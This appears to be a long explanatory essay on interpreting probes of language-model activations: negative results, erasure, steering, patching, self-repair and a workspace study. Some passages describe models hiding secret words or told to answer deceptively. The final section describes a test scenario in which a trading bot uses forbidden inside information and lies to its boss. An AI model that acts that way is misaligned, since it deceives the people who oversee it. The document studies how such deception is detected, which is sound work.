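**There may be too few examples.** Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the average activations for "yes" and "no" are a distance of 2 apart. Take the difference between the averages of the training examples as the probe's weights. With n training examples per class, the gap between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the score, is about

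4 / √(4 + 2 × 4,096/n)

The second term under the root comes from noise in the estimated weights, and it shrinks as n grows.

| Training examples per class | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 |

The activations are equally informative in every row, but with 50 examples per class the probe looks almost useless.

**The labels may be noisy.** Suppose half of the test examples are positive and a fraction e of all the labels are wrong at random. A probe whose true AUROC is A will then appear to have an AUROC of

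A(1 − 2e) + e

If 20 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect probe has a measured AUROC of only 0.80, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 measures 0.62. Errors in the training labels lower the score further. This matters for a property like deception, where annotators have to judge what the model was trying to do.

**The test data may differ from the training data.** Wolff and colleagues trained a classifier on brain activity recorded while people looked at the gratings, but it could not decode the tilts from the response to the flash. A classifier trained on responses to the flash could decode them. If they had tried only the first classifier, they would have missed the memory.

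### What "absent" can mean

Some of these causes make a probe miss information that is present in the activations. A model's activations hardly ever lack information about the text as a whole. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that, for almost any setting of its weights, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) gives different activations to different texts. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations.

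If the whole prompt can be recovered from a model's activations, so can anything that follows from it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argued that we would learn nothing about BERT from a perfect probe. For example, a probe that could reconstruct the sentence "Riga is the capital of Latvia" and look up the answer would succeed even on a model that had never learned any geography.

Information is strictly missing from a model's activations only when the text up to that point doesn't determine it. If a developer's test contains exactly the same text as a real user's request, the activations are the same too, so no probe can distinguish the two.

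In most other cases, "the model lacks the concept" has to mean that the model has not computed the concept in a form that a specified kind of probe can read. This claim is narrower but more useful, because the model still has to do work to compute a property that follows from the text.

### How much a failure should change our minds

How strongly a failed probe suggests that a concept is absent depends on the procedure's sensitivity, which is how often it would succeed if the concept were present. The procedure includes everything the researcher does, from labelling examples and choosing a layer to deciding what score counts as success.

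Suppose we run a probing procedure on 200 cases, and the concept is present in 100 of them. The procedure has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, so it fails in 95 of the 100 cases where the concept is absent. If its sensitivity is 60 per cent, it also fails in 40 of the cases where the concept is present, so the concept is absent in 95 of the 135 failures, or 70 per cent. If its sensitivity is 95 per cent, it fails in only 5 of the cases where the concept is present, so the concept is absent in 95 of the 100 failures.

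In general, Bayes' rule gives

P(absent | failure) = (1 − f)(1 − p) / [(1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − s)p]

where p is the probability, before the experiment, that the concept is present, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. The table uses p = 0.5 and f = 0.05.

| Sensitivity | Probability of absence after a failure | Probability of presence after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
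| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Low sensitivity weakens negative results much more than positive ones. A procedure that misses 40 per cent of the concepts present in a model can still provide good evidence when it finds one, but its failures are only weak evidence that a concept is absent.

The prior probability that the model encodes the concept also matters, and the model's behaviour is often the best guide to it. If a model's answers suggest a 90 per cent chance that it encodes the concept, and a probe with 95 per cent sensitivity fails, the probability that the concept is absent is still only 68 per cent. People in the memory experiments could still report the unattended grating, so the classifier's failure was not a good reason to doubt that they remembered it.

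Repeating a failed experiment strengthens the evidence for absence only if the failures have separate causes. At a sensitivity of 60 per cent, a second independent failure would raise the probability of absence from 0.70 to 0.85. But if the labels are wrong, a hundred probes trained on them can all fail for that reason.

Researchers can estimate sensitivity with positive controls, by running the same procedure on properties they already know the model encodes. If the procedure detects 18 out of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, but with so few controls the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The probability that the concept is absent after a failed probe could then be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.99. A single positive control shows that a procedure can work, but provides very little evidence about how often it does.

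The controls also have to resemble the target. A probe that can tell French from English may be unable to detect something as subtle as a false belief, just as success in decoding a face's viewpoint did not predict success in decoding its identity.

### A probe that could not read the prompt

Sion tested whether a model that chooses between two paths also represents the one it rejects. Each prompt described a small map in which actions A and B led through separate branches of arbitrarily named states to different rewards. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it had to answer with the better action. Just before the model answered, Sion used a probe to try to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the branch it was about to reject.

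The prompts came in pairs with different unchosen branches, and the probe had to be right about both. Guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs (1/36). Sion fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it once on new data. The probe got both right in 2.0% of the 293 pairs. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, got both right in 19.5%.

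Sion found that, on the development data, the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. Ordinary linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with an accuracy of at least 0.97, so the activations did not cause the failure. The probe's failure to detect the path the model rejects therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't represent that path.

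The probe failed because it compared the model's activation with the average embedding of the tokens in each candidate's name, taken out of context. Sion replaced these embeddings with the model's activations from where it read each name in the prompt. Accuracy on the first state of the chosen branch rose from near chance to about 0.96, and accuracy on the original target reached 0.82 for single prompts.

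Before the final test, Sion had trained probes at 17 depths in the model, and the best had scored only 0.030. Trying many depths guards against looking in the wrong layer, but it could not help here because every probe had the same flaw.

Repairing the probe did not settle the question, because a probe could now succeed by elimination. Each map had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so detecting the chosen state was enough to identify the other. This strategy got both prompts right in 81.8% of the pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe that targeted the unchosen state directly.

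Sion therefore redesigned the maps so that two paths continued from the first state of the rejected branch, one to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each pair of prompts swapped which path led to the reward but kept the names and the chosen branch the same. The probe had to identify the path to the reward, and random guessing would be right half the time. As a positive control, the probe also had to identify the first state of the chosen branch among twelve names with an accuracy of at least 0.80.

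| Stage | Layer | Positive control (chance 0.08) | Path on the rejected branch (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 56 | 0.399 | 0.479 |
| After changing layer and adding data | 40 | 0.886 | 0.521 |

In the first attempt, the probe failed on the positive control as well as the target, so Sion called the result inconclusive. Sion had chosen layer 56 by comparing scores on the target, but those scores were close to chance at every layer, so the choice was almost arbitrary. For the second attempt, Sion chose the layer where the probe did best on the positive control. This is a better method when a concept may be absent, because the scores for an absent concept can't be used to find the best layer.

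The other problem was too little training data. This was visible in the learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. Accuracy on the positive control was 0.394 with about 218 training prompts, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A curve that is still rising means the probe needs more data, and with more data it did pass. If the target's curve is flat while the curve for a similar control rises, a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation for the failure. The target may still be encoded more weakly and need far more data.

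The second negative result is much better evidence than the first because it comes with a successful control that closely resembles the target. The probe identified which path continued on the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756. On the rejected branch, its accuracy was 0.521, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.18).

A non-significant result does not by itself show that an effect is small, because a small study can fail to detect a large effect. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is small. They decide in advance what difference from chance would be large enough to matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes all differences of that size or larger. Sion's 95 per cent interval ran from 0.480 to 0.557. It would pass with a margin of 10 percentage points, since it lies between 0.40 and 0.60, but not with a margin of 5. The test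 must cover differences below chance as well as above it, because a probe that reliably gives reversed answers has also found something, as can happen with truth probes on a model that lies.

Sion decided against a further test on new data. If the true advantage over chance was only 0.02, a test with about 600 groups of prompts would have detected it 35 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on the order of the text. In the prompts described so far, the rules that differed came after the names, so the activations representing the two candidate states were identical within each pair. When the rules came first, accuracy rose to 0.703. The model therefore encodes something about the rejected branch that a probe can read, at least when the rules come before the names. With the other order, the model may have computed at an earlier token which path led to the reward and not carried the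 answer forward to the last token.

Sion's work also shows why the false-positive rate needs checking. The original plan for the redesigned maps was to count how often the probe got both prompts in a pair right and to treat 0.25 as chance. But the two prompts in a pair always have different correct answers, so a probe that always gives two different answers in random order gets both right half the time. In simulations, such a probe met the planned criterion for success every time. Sion found the mistake before collecting the data and scored each prompt separately instead.

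### An oracle with a blind spot

A procedure can pass a positive control even if it can barely detect one particular concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this problem in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. A researcher can ask an oracle what a model is hiding without training a new probe for every possibility.

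Researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each copy had a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and gave hints without saying it. They then trained one oracle on the activations of the original model and others on the activations of the copies. An oracle trained on the copy that hid "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf".

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word (%) | Named the word or a close associate (%) |
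|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

These figures are for copies that were trained only on the game and that would give hints. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

Each oracle's blind spot depended on its training. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a much higher probability to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A researcher who tested the "leaf" oracle on other words would have overestimated its ability to find "leaf". If the word has an even chance of being present and the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, the probability that the word is absent after a failure is 0.77 using the overestimated sensitivity of 71 per cent, but only 0.59 using the true sensitivity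 of 35 per cent.

Bersia and Gaintseva then applied linear probes to the oracles' own activations. The probes could identify which of the five words the copy was hiding with about 93 per cent accuracy when the copy had been giving hints, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But when the researchers converted the same activations into a ranking of every word in the vocabulary, "leaf" typically came 8,788th in the "leaf" oracle, compared with third in the oracle trained on the original model.

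The linear probes are weaker evidence than they look because their training and test examples came from the same ten copies of the model. They may have identified which copy produced an activation rather than the word that copy was hiding. Two other results support the conclusion better. The oracle trained on the original model could name the word from the same copies' activations, so those activations contained information that an oracle could use. Removing the effects of an oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 also raised the probability of the correct word, but removing them from earlier layers did not. This second result suggests that the oracle had taken in the information but learned not to turn it into an answer.

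The best control for an oracle is to test for the same concept in a model known to have it, using several oracles trained on different data. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is a useful second check because, unlike an oracle's, its output doesn't have to be expressed in words.

### How to word a negative result

"The model does not represent X" claims more than any failed probe can establish. A claim with a stated scope could take this form:

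> A [kind of] probe did not detect [concept] in [model] at [layers and token positions], on [kind of text], with labels defined by [rule]. It was trained on [number] examples. It scored [value], with a 95 per cent interval from [low] to [high], which rules out differences from chance larger than [margin chosen in advance]. The same procedure detected [number] of [number] similar concepts known to be present.

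If the researcher did not choose a margin in advance, the sentence should give only the interval. For Sion's final result, it would read:

A probe at layer 40 of Gemma-4-31B-it did not detect which path on the rejected branch led to a reward. The probe compared the activation just before the answer with the activations for the candidate states, and was trained on 700 groups of related maps. The prompts gave the relevant rules after the names. Accuracy was 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557), where chance is 0.5. The same procedure detected the corresponding path on the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756.

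## What shows that a model uses the information a probe reads?

Neuroscientists can silence part of a monkey's brain for a few hours and see whether its decisions change. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, did this with monkeys that judged the overall direction of a moving pattern and answered by looking at one of two targets. They studied the motion area MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). While a monkey watches the pattern, activity in LIP gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger, as if the neurons were adding up evidence. Many neuroscientists therefore thought that LIP helps to compute the decision.

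Katz and colleagues first measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. This measure, called choice probability, is an AUROC, so a value of 0.5 is chance level. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm the silencing.

| Area | Average choice probability | Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing |
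|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys' choices were much easier to predict from LIP than from MT, but they judged motion about as well with LIP silenced. When the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced part of MT doesn't cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys less alert. In a different task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP did make them less likely to choose the one on the side opposite the silenced area.

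Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, argue that LIP does contribute to such judgements but that other neurons can take over. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and looked at the first 100 trials afterwards. All four monkeys became biased against the target on the opposite side. In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from session to session. Averaging over many sessions could easily hide an effect like this.

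Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none, perhaps because their smaller injections left enough of LIP working from the start. However, the later experiment mainly biased choices towards one side. Its effects on sensitivity to motion were inconsistent, so it shows that LIP influences the choice but not that LIP adds up the evidence. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports a more specific effect from silencing the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. The monkeys took longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak, as expected if they needed more evidence before committing.

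Researchers can run similar experiments on language models by erasing a concept from the activations, adding a direction to them, or swapping in activations from another input. As with the monkeys, it matters whether the output changes in the way we would expect from the concept's meaning.

### Erasing a concept

If a model uses a concept, removing it should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed a test of this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021):

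1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and compare its predictions with the original ones.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. When they applied the test to BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

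The repetition in step 3 is necessary because removing one probe's direction often leaves some of the information behind. In the earlier example with two measurement channels, x1 was signal plus noise and x2 was noise alone, so the ideal decoder was x1 − x2. Removing that decoder's direction leaves both channels equal to the noise plus half the signal.

| Signal | Noise | Both channels after removing the decoder's direction | Both channels after LEACE |
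|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | −2.5 | −3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −1 | −3 | −3.5 | −3 |

A new probe on the third column would still have an AUROC of 0.75. A second round of removal would erase the rest of the signal, but also all of the noise, which might be something else the model needs.

The last column uses a method from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). They prove that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a single yes-or-no property, and activations with an average of zero, the formula is

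x′ = x − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where c lists each number's covariance with the label and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, c is (1, 0) and the fraction works out as x1 − x2, which is the signal. LEACE therefore subtracts the signal from x1 and leaves x2 alone. It uses the decoder's weights to measure the signal and the activation pattern to remove it.

If erasing a concept harms the model much more than erasing random directions does, the later layers probably used something that was erased. This may be a correlated property rather than the concept itself. For example, erasing "French" might also remove information about accented letters. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites the requirement that an erasure be complete, removing all of the target, and selective, leaving other information intact.

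If erasing the concept has no effect, the model may still have used it in a form that a linear method cannot remove. In the earlier example, where only the product of two numbers reveals whether a text is French, neither number covaries with the language. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a later layer could still multiply the two numbers to identify the language.

### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a direction to the activations and observing the output, as in the earlier experiment that made a Qwen model write Chinese. Success shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

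A large push can also create an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose that French texts score 1 along a direction and English texts score −1, and that a later neuron responds only to scores above 3. The neuron plays no part in processing ordinary text, but pushing an English text by 5 would activate it. Researchers should therefore compare the size of the push with the natural gap between the two classes, and check whether a smaller push has a proportionate effect.

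Researchers also need to compare the effect with that of random pushes of the same size. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined a direction that separated different kinds of reasoning problem. Pushing along it changed the model's behaviour about as much as random pushes did (p = 0.286). Other analyses in the study suggested that the direction reflected the format of the problems.

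The best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for steering the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text, and tried to change which one it followed. Steering with an average of several probes scored 0.53 on the study's measure of success. Steering with the direction that best separated the classes scored only 0.156 and also caused refusals and repetition.

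The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the best layer to steer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), emotion probes on the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were most accurate at layer 27, but steering worked best at layer 20. One likely reason is that layer 27 is so close to the output that few layers can respond to a change there. A researcher who steered only at the layer with the best probe could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

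Even when steering a model along a direction has a strong, specific effect, the direction may represent a different concept from the one being tested. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that directions for whether an argument is plausible also changed models' judgements of whether it is logically valid, and that validity directions changed judgements of plausibility. The more closely a model's two directions were aligned, the more its judgements of validity depended on plausibility. A researcher who had tested only the plausibility direction on questions about validity might have mistaken it for a validity direction.

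Steering is more convincing when the concept predicts many outputs in detail. In Othello-GPT, steering one disc's representation from "yours" to "mine" changed the set of predicted moves to almost exactly the legal moves on the new board. A general disturbance, or a direction for something else, would be unlikely to do that.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real input:

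1. Choose two inputs that differ in the concept and should produce different outputs.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations.
3. Run it on the first input again, but replace one activation, or part of one, with its counterpart from the second.
4. Check whether the output changes to the one that suits the second input.

If it does, the replaced part contains something that can determine the answer. Replacing a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two inputs, so researchers who want to test one concept usually replace only the component along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

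h′ = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁)·v)v

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the first and second inputs.

This narrower test can produce a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how, using a small network like the one below. The activation has three numbers, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, where the subscripts now refer to positions in the activation. A positive output means "French".

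| Input | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| French text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English text patched along (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The network normally relies only on the third number. The first number varies with the language but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is always 0 without patching. Patching along a direction that mixes the first and second numbers turns a difference in the first into a change in the second, and the output becomes "French". A probe along the same direction would identify the language perfectly. The direction therefore passes both the patching and probing tests, although the network does not normally use it.

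Patching the first and second numbers separately would reveal the problem, because neither change alone affects the output. Another warning sign is that the second number becomes 1, a value it never has on a real text. In larger models, researchers can split a direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of later weights and a part that does, then check whether the effect of patching depends on combining the two.

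Makelov and colleagues also found such directions in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the criterion for an "illusion" would also reject some good explanations, and attributed the examples in real models to how the directions were trained and tested. The toy example still shows that a successful patch is not enough to identify the model's normal mechanism.

### When a concept is used but removing it changes nothing

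Networks can keep several copies of the same information. Suppose two attention heads each produce a signal that a text is French, and a later layer uses the larger signal. Removing either head alone has no effect, so a researcher has to remove both to see that the model depends on the pair.

Sometimes a second component becomes active only after the first has been removed. Wang and colleagues found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that normally contributed little took over much of the copying. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers and named it *The Hydra Effect*.

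This is called self-repair. It resembles the monkeys' adaptation, except that a language model compensates while processing a single text, without any change to its weights, rather than over hundreds of trials.

Part of the effect occurs because the model rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. If removing a head's output makes the activation smaller, the rescaling increases everything that remains, including other signals for the same answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this rescaling can make up for up to 30 per cent of a removed head's direct effect on the output, and that the repair is usually incomplete and varies a lot between prompts.

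Researchers can prevent self-repair by holding later components at the values they had in the original run. If removing the component then changes the output, it did contribute, and the later components had been compensating for its loss. If the output still doesn't change, there is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the information, at least in the parts of the model and the tasks tested.

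### Information that the task doesn't need

Models can also encode properties that have no use in their training task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found this in models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded properties, such as verb tense, that never varied in the training data.

Much of what the probes detected came from pretrained word embeddings, since a word such as "walked" itself indicates its tense. In separate experiments with artificial data, probes even detected properties that the researchers had added as random noise. Training puts no particular pressure on a model to remove harmless information.

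*FactoryBench* (2026) reports a more recent case in which a probe's results differ from a model's answers. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sensor readings from industrial robots and asked whether there was a fault. The model answered "yes" for every recording, although only 38 per cent contained a fault. They also asked it to choose among six types of fault. The table compares its accuracy with that of linear probes.

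| Method | Is there a fault? | Which type of fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on simple statistics of the readings | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The model always answered "yes" regardless of the recording, so it did not use the information about faults to answer this question. Two control probes detected faults just as well, one from an untrained network and the other from simple statistics such as the average and range of each sensor's readings. The model may therefore never have computed whether there was a fault, rather than knowing about it and failing to report it.

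The comparison is also uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples while the model had to answer without any. The model might have done better with some examples in its prompt.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why a model may answer a question about an image wrongly. They gave small models pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They call an error a "perceptual failure" if a linear probe cannot detect the difference, and a "cognitive failure" if the probe can detect it but the model still answers incorrectly. The distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but the untrained network in *FactoryBench* suggests caution about the "cognitive failure" label, because a probe can succeed on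 information that the model does not use.

### Which parts of a probe matter to the output?

A probe's direction can combine information the model uses with information it ignores. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and examined a truth probe at layer 20.

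They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is on a particular text. The researchers ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and again by how much small changes in their activity shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but it means the probe and the output depended mostly on different features.

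Next they removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27 |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6 |
| Random | 1 |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than removing the shared ones, but affected the model's answers less. The difference in the effect on answers was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half: 12 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones.

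The shared features were chosen partly because the output was sensitive to them, so removing them would be expected to have a larger effect. The ranking by probe weights also ignores how active each feature is. A feature can align perfectly with the probe but be inactive on most statements, where removing it has no effect. When the researchers took activity into account, removing 16 features chosen using only the probe changed 17.6 per cent of the answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 most closely aligned. The low figure for probe-only features is therefore partly due to a poor selection method.

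The direction in which answers change can also help show what features do. In a test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and did not make the model more accurate. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True" rather than towards answering truthfully.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation with a related method in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They traced which features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one group.

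| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 |
| Those contributing only to the probe | 41.3 | 0 |
| Those contributing only to the next token | 101.8 | 100 |

Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation, because each change affects one measure but not the other. The dissociation was less clear for truthfulness, because removing the probe's own features also changed the next token in 25 per cent of cases.

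This result is again less surprising because the researchers had already excluded features that appeared to affect the next token. The test also measures only the next token. A model might recognize an insult and use that information later in the reply, when deciding whether to warn the user, even if recognizing it doesn't change the next word. This limit matters especially for deception, because a model may form a plan long before acting on it.

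### Harding's criteria, and a limit on causal tests

Harding combines decoding with interventions in the three criteria for representation introduced earlier. For a model that has to answer in the language of the user's message, they would work as follows:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the language, which a probe can test, with suitable baselines.
- **Use.** The model relies on that information to choose the language of its answer, so erasing it should make the model worse at the task.
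- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the language. If a researcher makes an English message register as French, the model should answer in French.

A probe tests only the first criterion, that the activation contains the information. In *FactoryBench*, the information about faults met this criterion but not the second, that the model uses it for the question asked. The misrepresentation criterion is more specific than use. Erasing part of an activation might harm the model only because later layers depend on a certain amount of activity there, regardless of what that activity represents. Changing that part from "English" to "French" and getting a good French answer would rule out this explanation.

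The criteria still don't settle how complicated a method researchers may use to find the concept in the activations. The earlier dispute over powerful probes was about the same question, which also affects interventions.

To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers can look for a map that translates its activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They translate the activations from two inputs, swap the value of one variable between them, translate the result back and let the network continue. If the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap, the test counts as a success.

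Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be any function, however complicated. In one experiment, they used an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found maps that passed the test every time on language models with random weights, even though these models could not complete such sentences.

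This is possible because different inputs almost always produce different activations. A powerful map can identify the inputs from their activations and produce an activation that leads to the required output. The map has then learned the algorithm, and the network only produces the answer.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. But that restriction assumes something about how models store concepts that the test can't establish by itself. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check, because success there would show that a map can pass the test even when the network has learned nothing.

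### Information available to many computations

Most of these tests check whether a concept affects one kind of output. A model uses a concept in a stronger sense when many different computations can draw on the same representation of it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for such representations, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The paper studies only this sharing of information and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

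They start from the idea that a concept in the workspace should be one the model is ready to put into words. To find such concepts, they measure how a small change to the activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in final activation / change in current activation)

J is a matrix because each number in the current activation can affect every number in the final one. Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the current activation along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output "Spanish" at some point. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

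One experiment tested whether many computations can use the same representation by exchanging the amounts of the "France" and "China" directions in the model's activations. On prompts about France, such as ones asking for its capital, language or continent, the same swap made the model answer about China instead. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the evidence that many computations can use the same representation is uneven.

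Another experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The passages didn't name their language, but the lens could read its name at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers swapped that name for another language's in the model's internal representation and checked whether the answers changed to match.

| Task | Language readable | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
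| Answer a question that depends on it, such as naming an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | No |

After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. To do this, it must have had some information about the language, which was probably also present in a form the swap did not change. Whether the model uses the language direction therefore depends on the task, even for the same passage, and a probe could score equally well whether or not the task uses it.

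A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the workspace. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When asked how many characters a line contained, it represented the number in the workspace, and changing that representation from "46" to a number in the sixties changed the answer to "65". A researcher who looked only in the workspace would have missed the count during ordinary writing.

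The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. It selects directions by their average effect on the model's words, so changing those directions is expected to change what the model reports. The results on reasoning are better evidence that the model uses a concept more widely, because the concept never appears in the prompt or the answer. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

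The researchers also examined how ordinary probe directions relate to the workspace. They made a direction for each unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split each direction into a part built from at most 25 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent.

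Even the remainder's 28 per cent success rate depended mostly on the workspace. When the researchers held the workspace part at its original value, so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there, the rate fell to 6 per cent. So most of the direction had little influence on these answers except through the small part that the model could also put into words.

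## What does a successful deception probe detect?

A common test for deception probes, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, has a language model play a trading bot called Alpha. The model receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. When a probe scores the reply as deceptive, it could be responding to any of these:

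| What the probe might detect | Example |
|---|---|
| A false statement | The bot misreads a chart and says the share price fell when it rose |
| A lie | It says it had no inside information, although it believes it did |
| Misleading without lying | It truthfully says that the company's last report was strong, so that the boss will take this as the reason for the trade |
| An intention to deceive | It is trying to give the boss a false belief, whatever words it uses |
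| An instruction to deceive | Its prompt tells it to hide the tip |

False statements, statements the speaker believes are false, and attempts to deceive often occur together, but they don't have to. An honest mistake is false without being a lie, and an actor says things he believes are false without trying to fool anyone. Someone can also try to deceive without lying, by telling the truth because she expects the listener to disbelieve it. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, a brain-scanning study, counts this as deception. A lie can also turn out to be true if the speaker is wrong about the facts.

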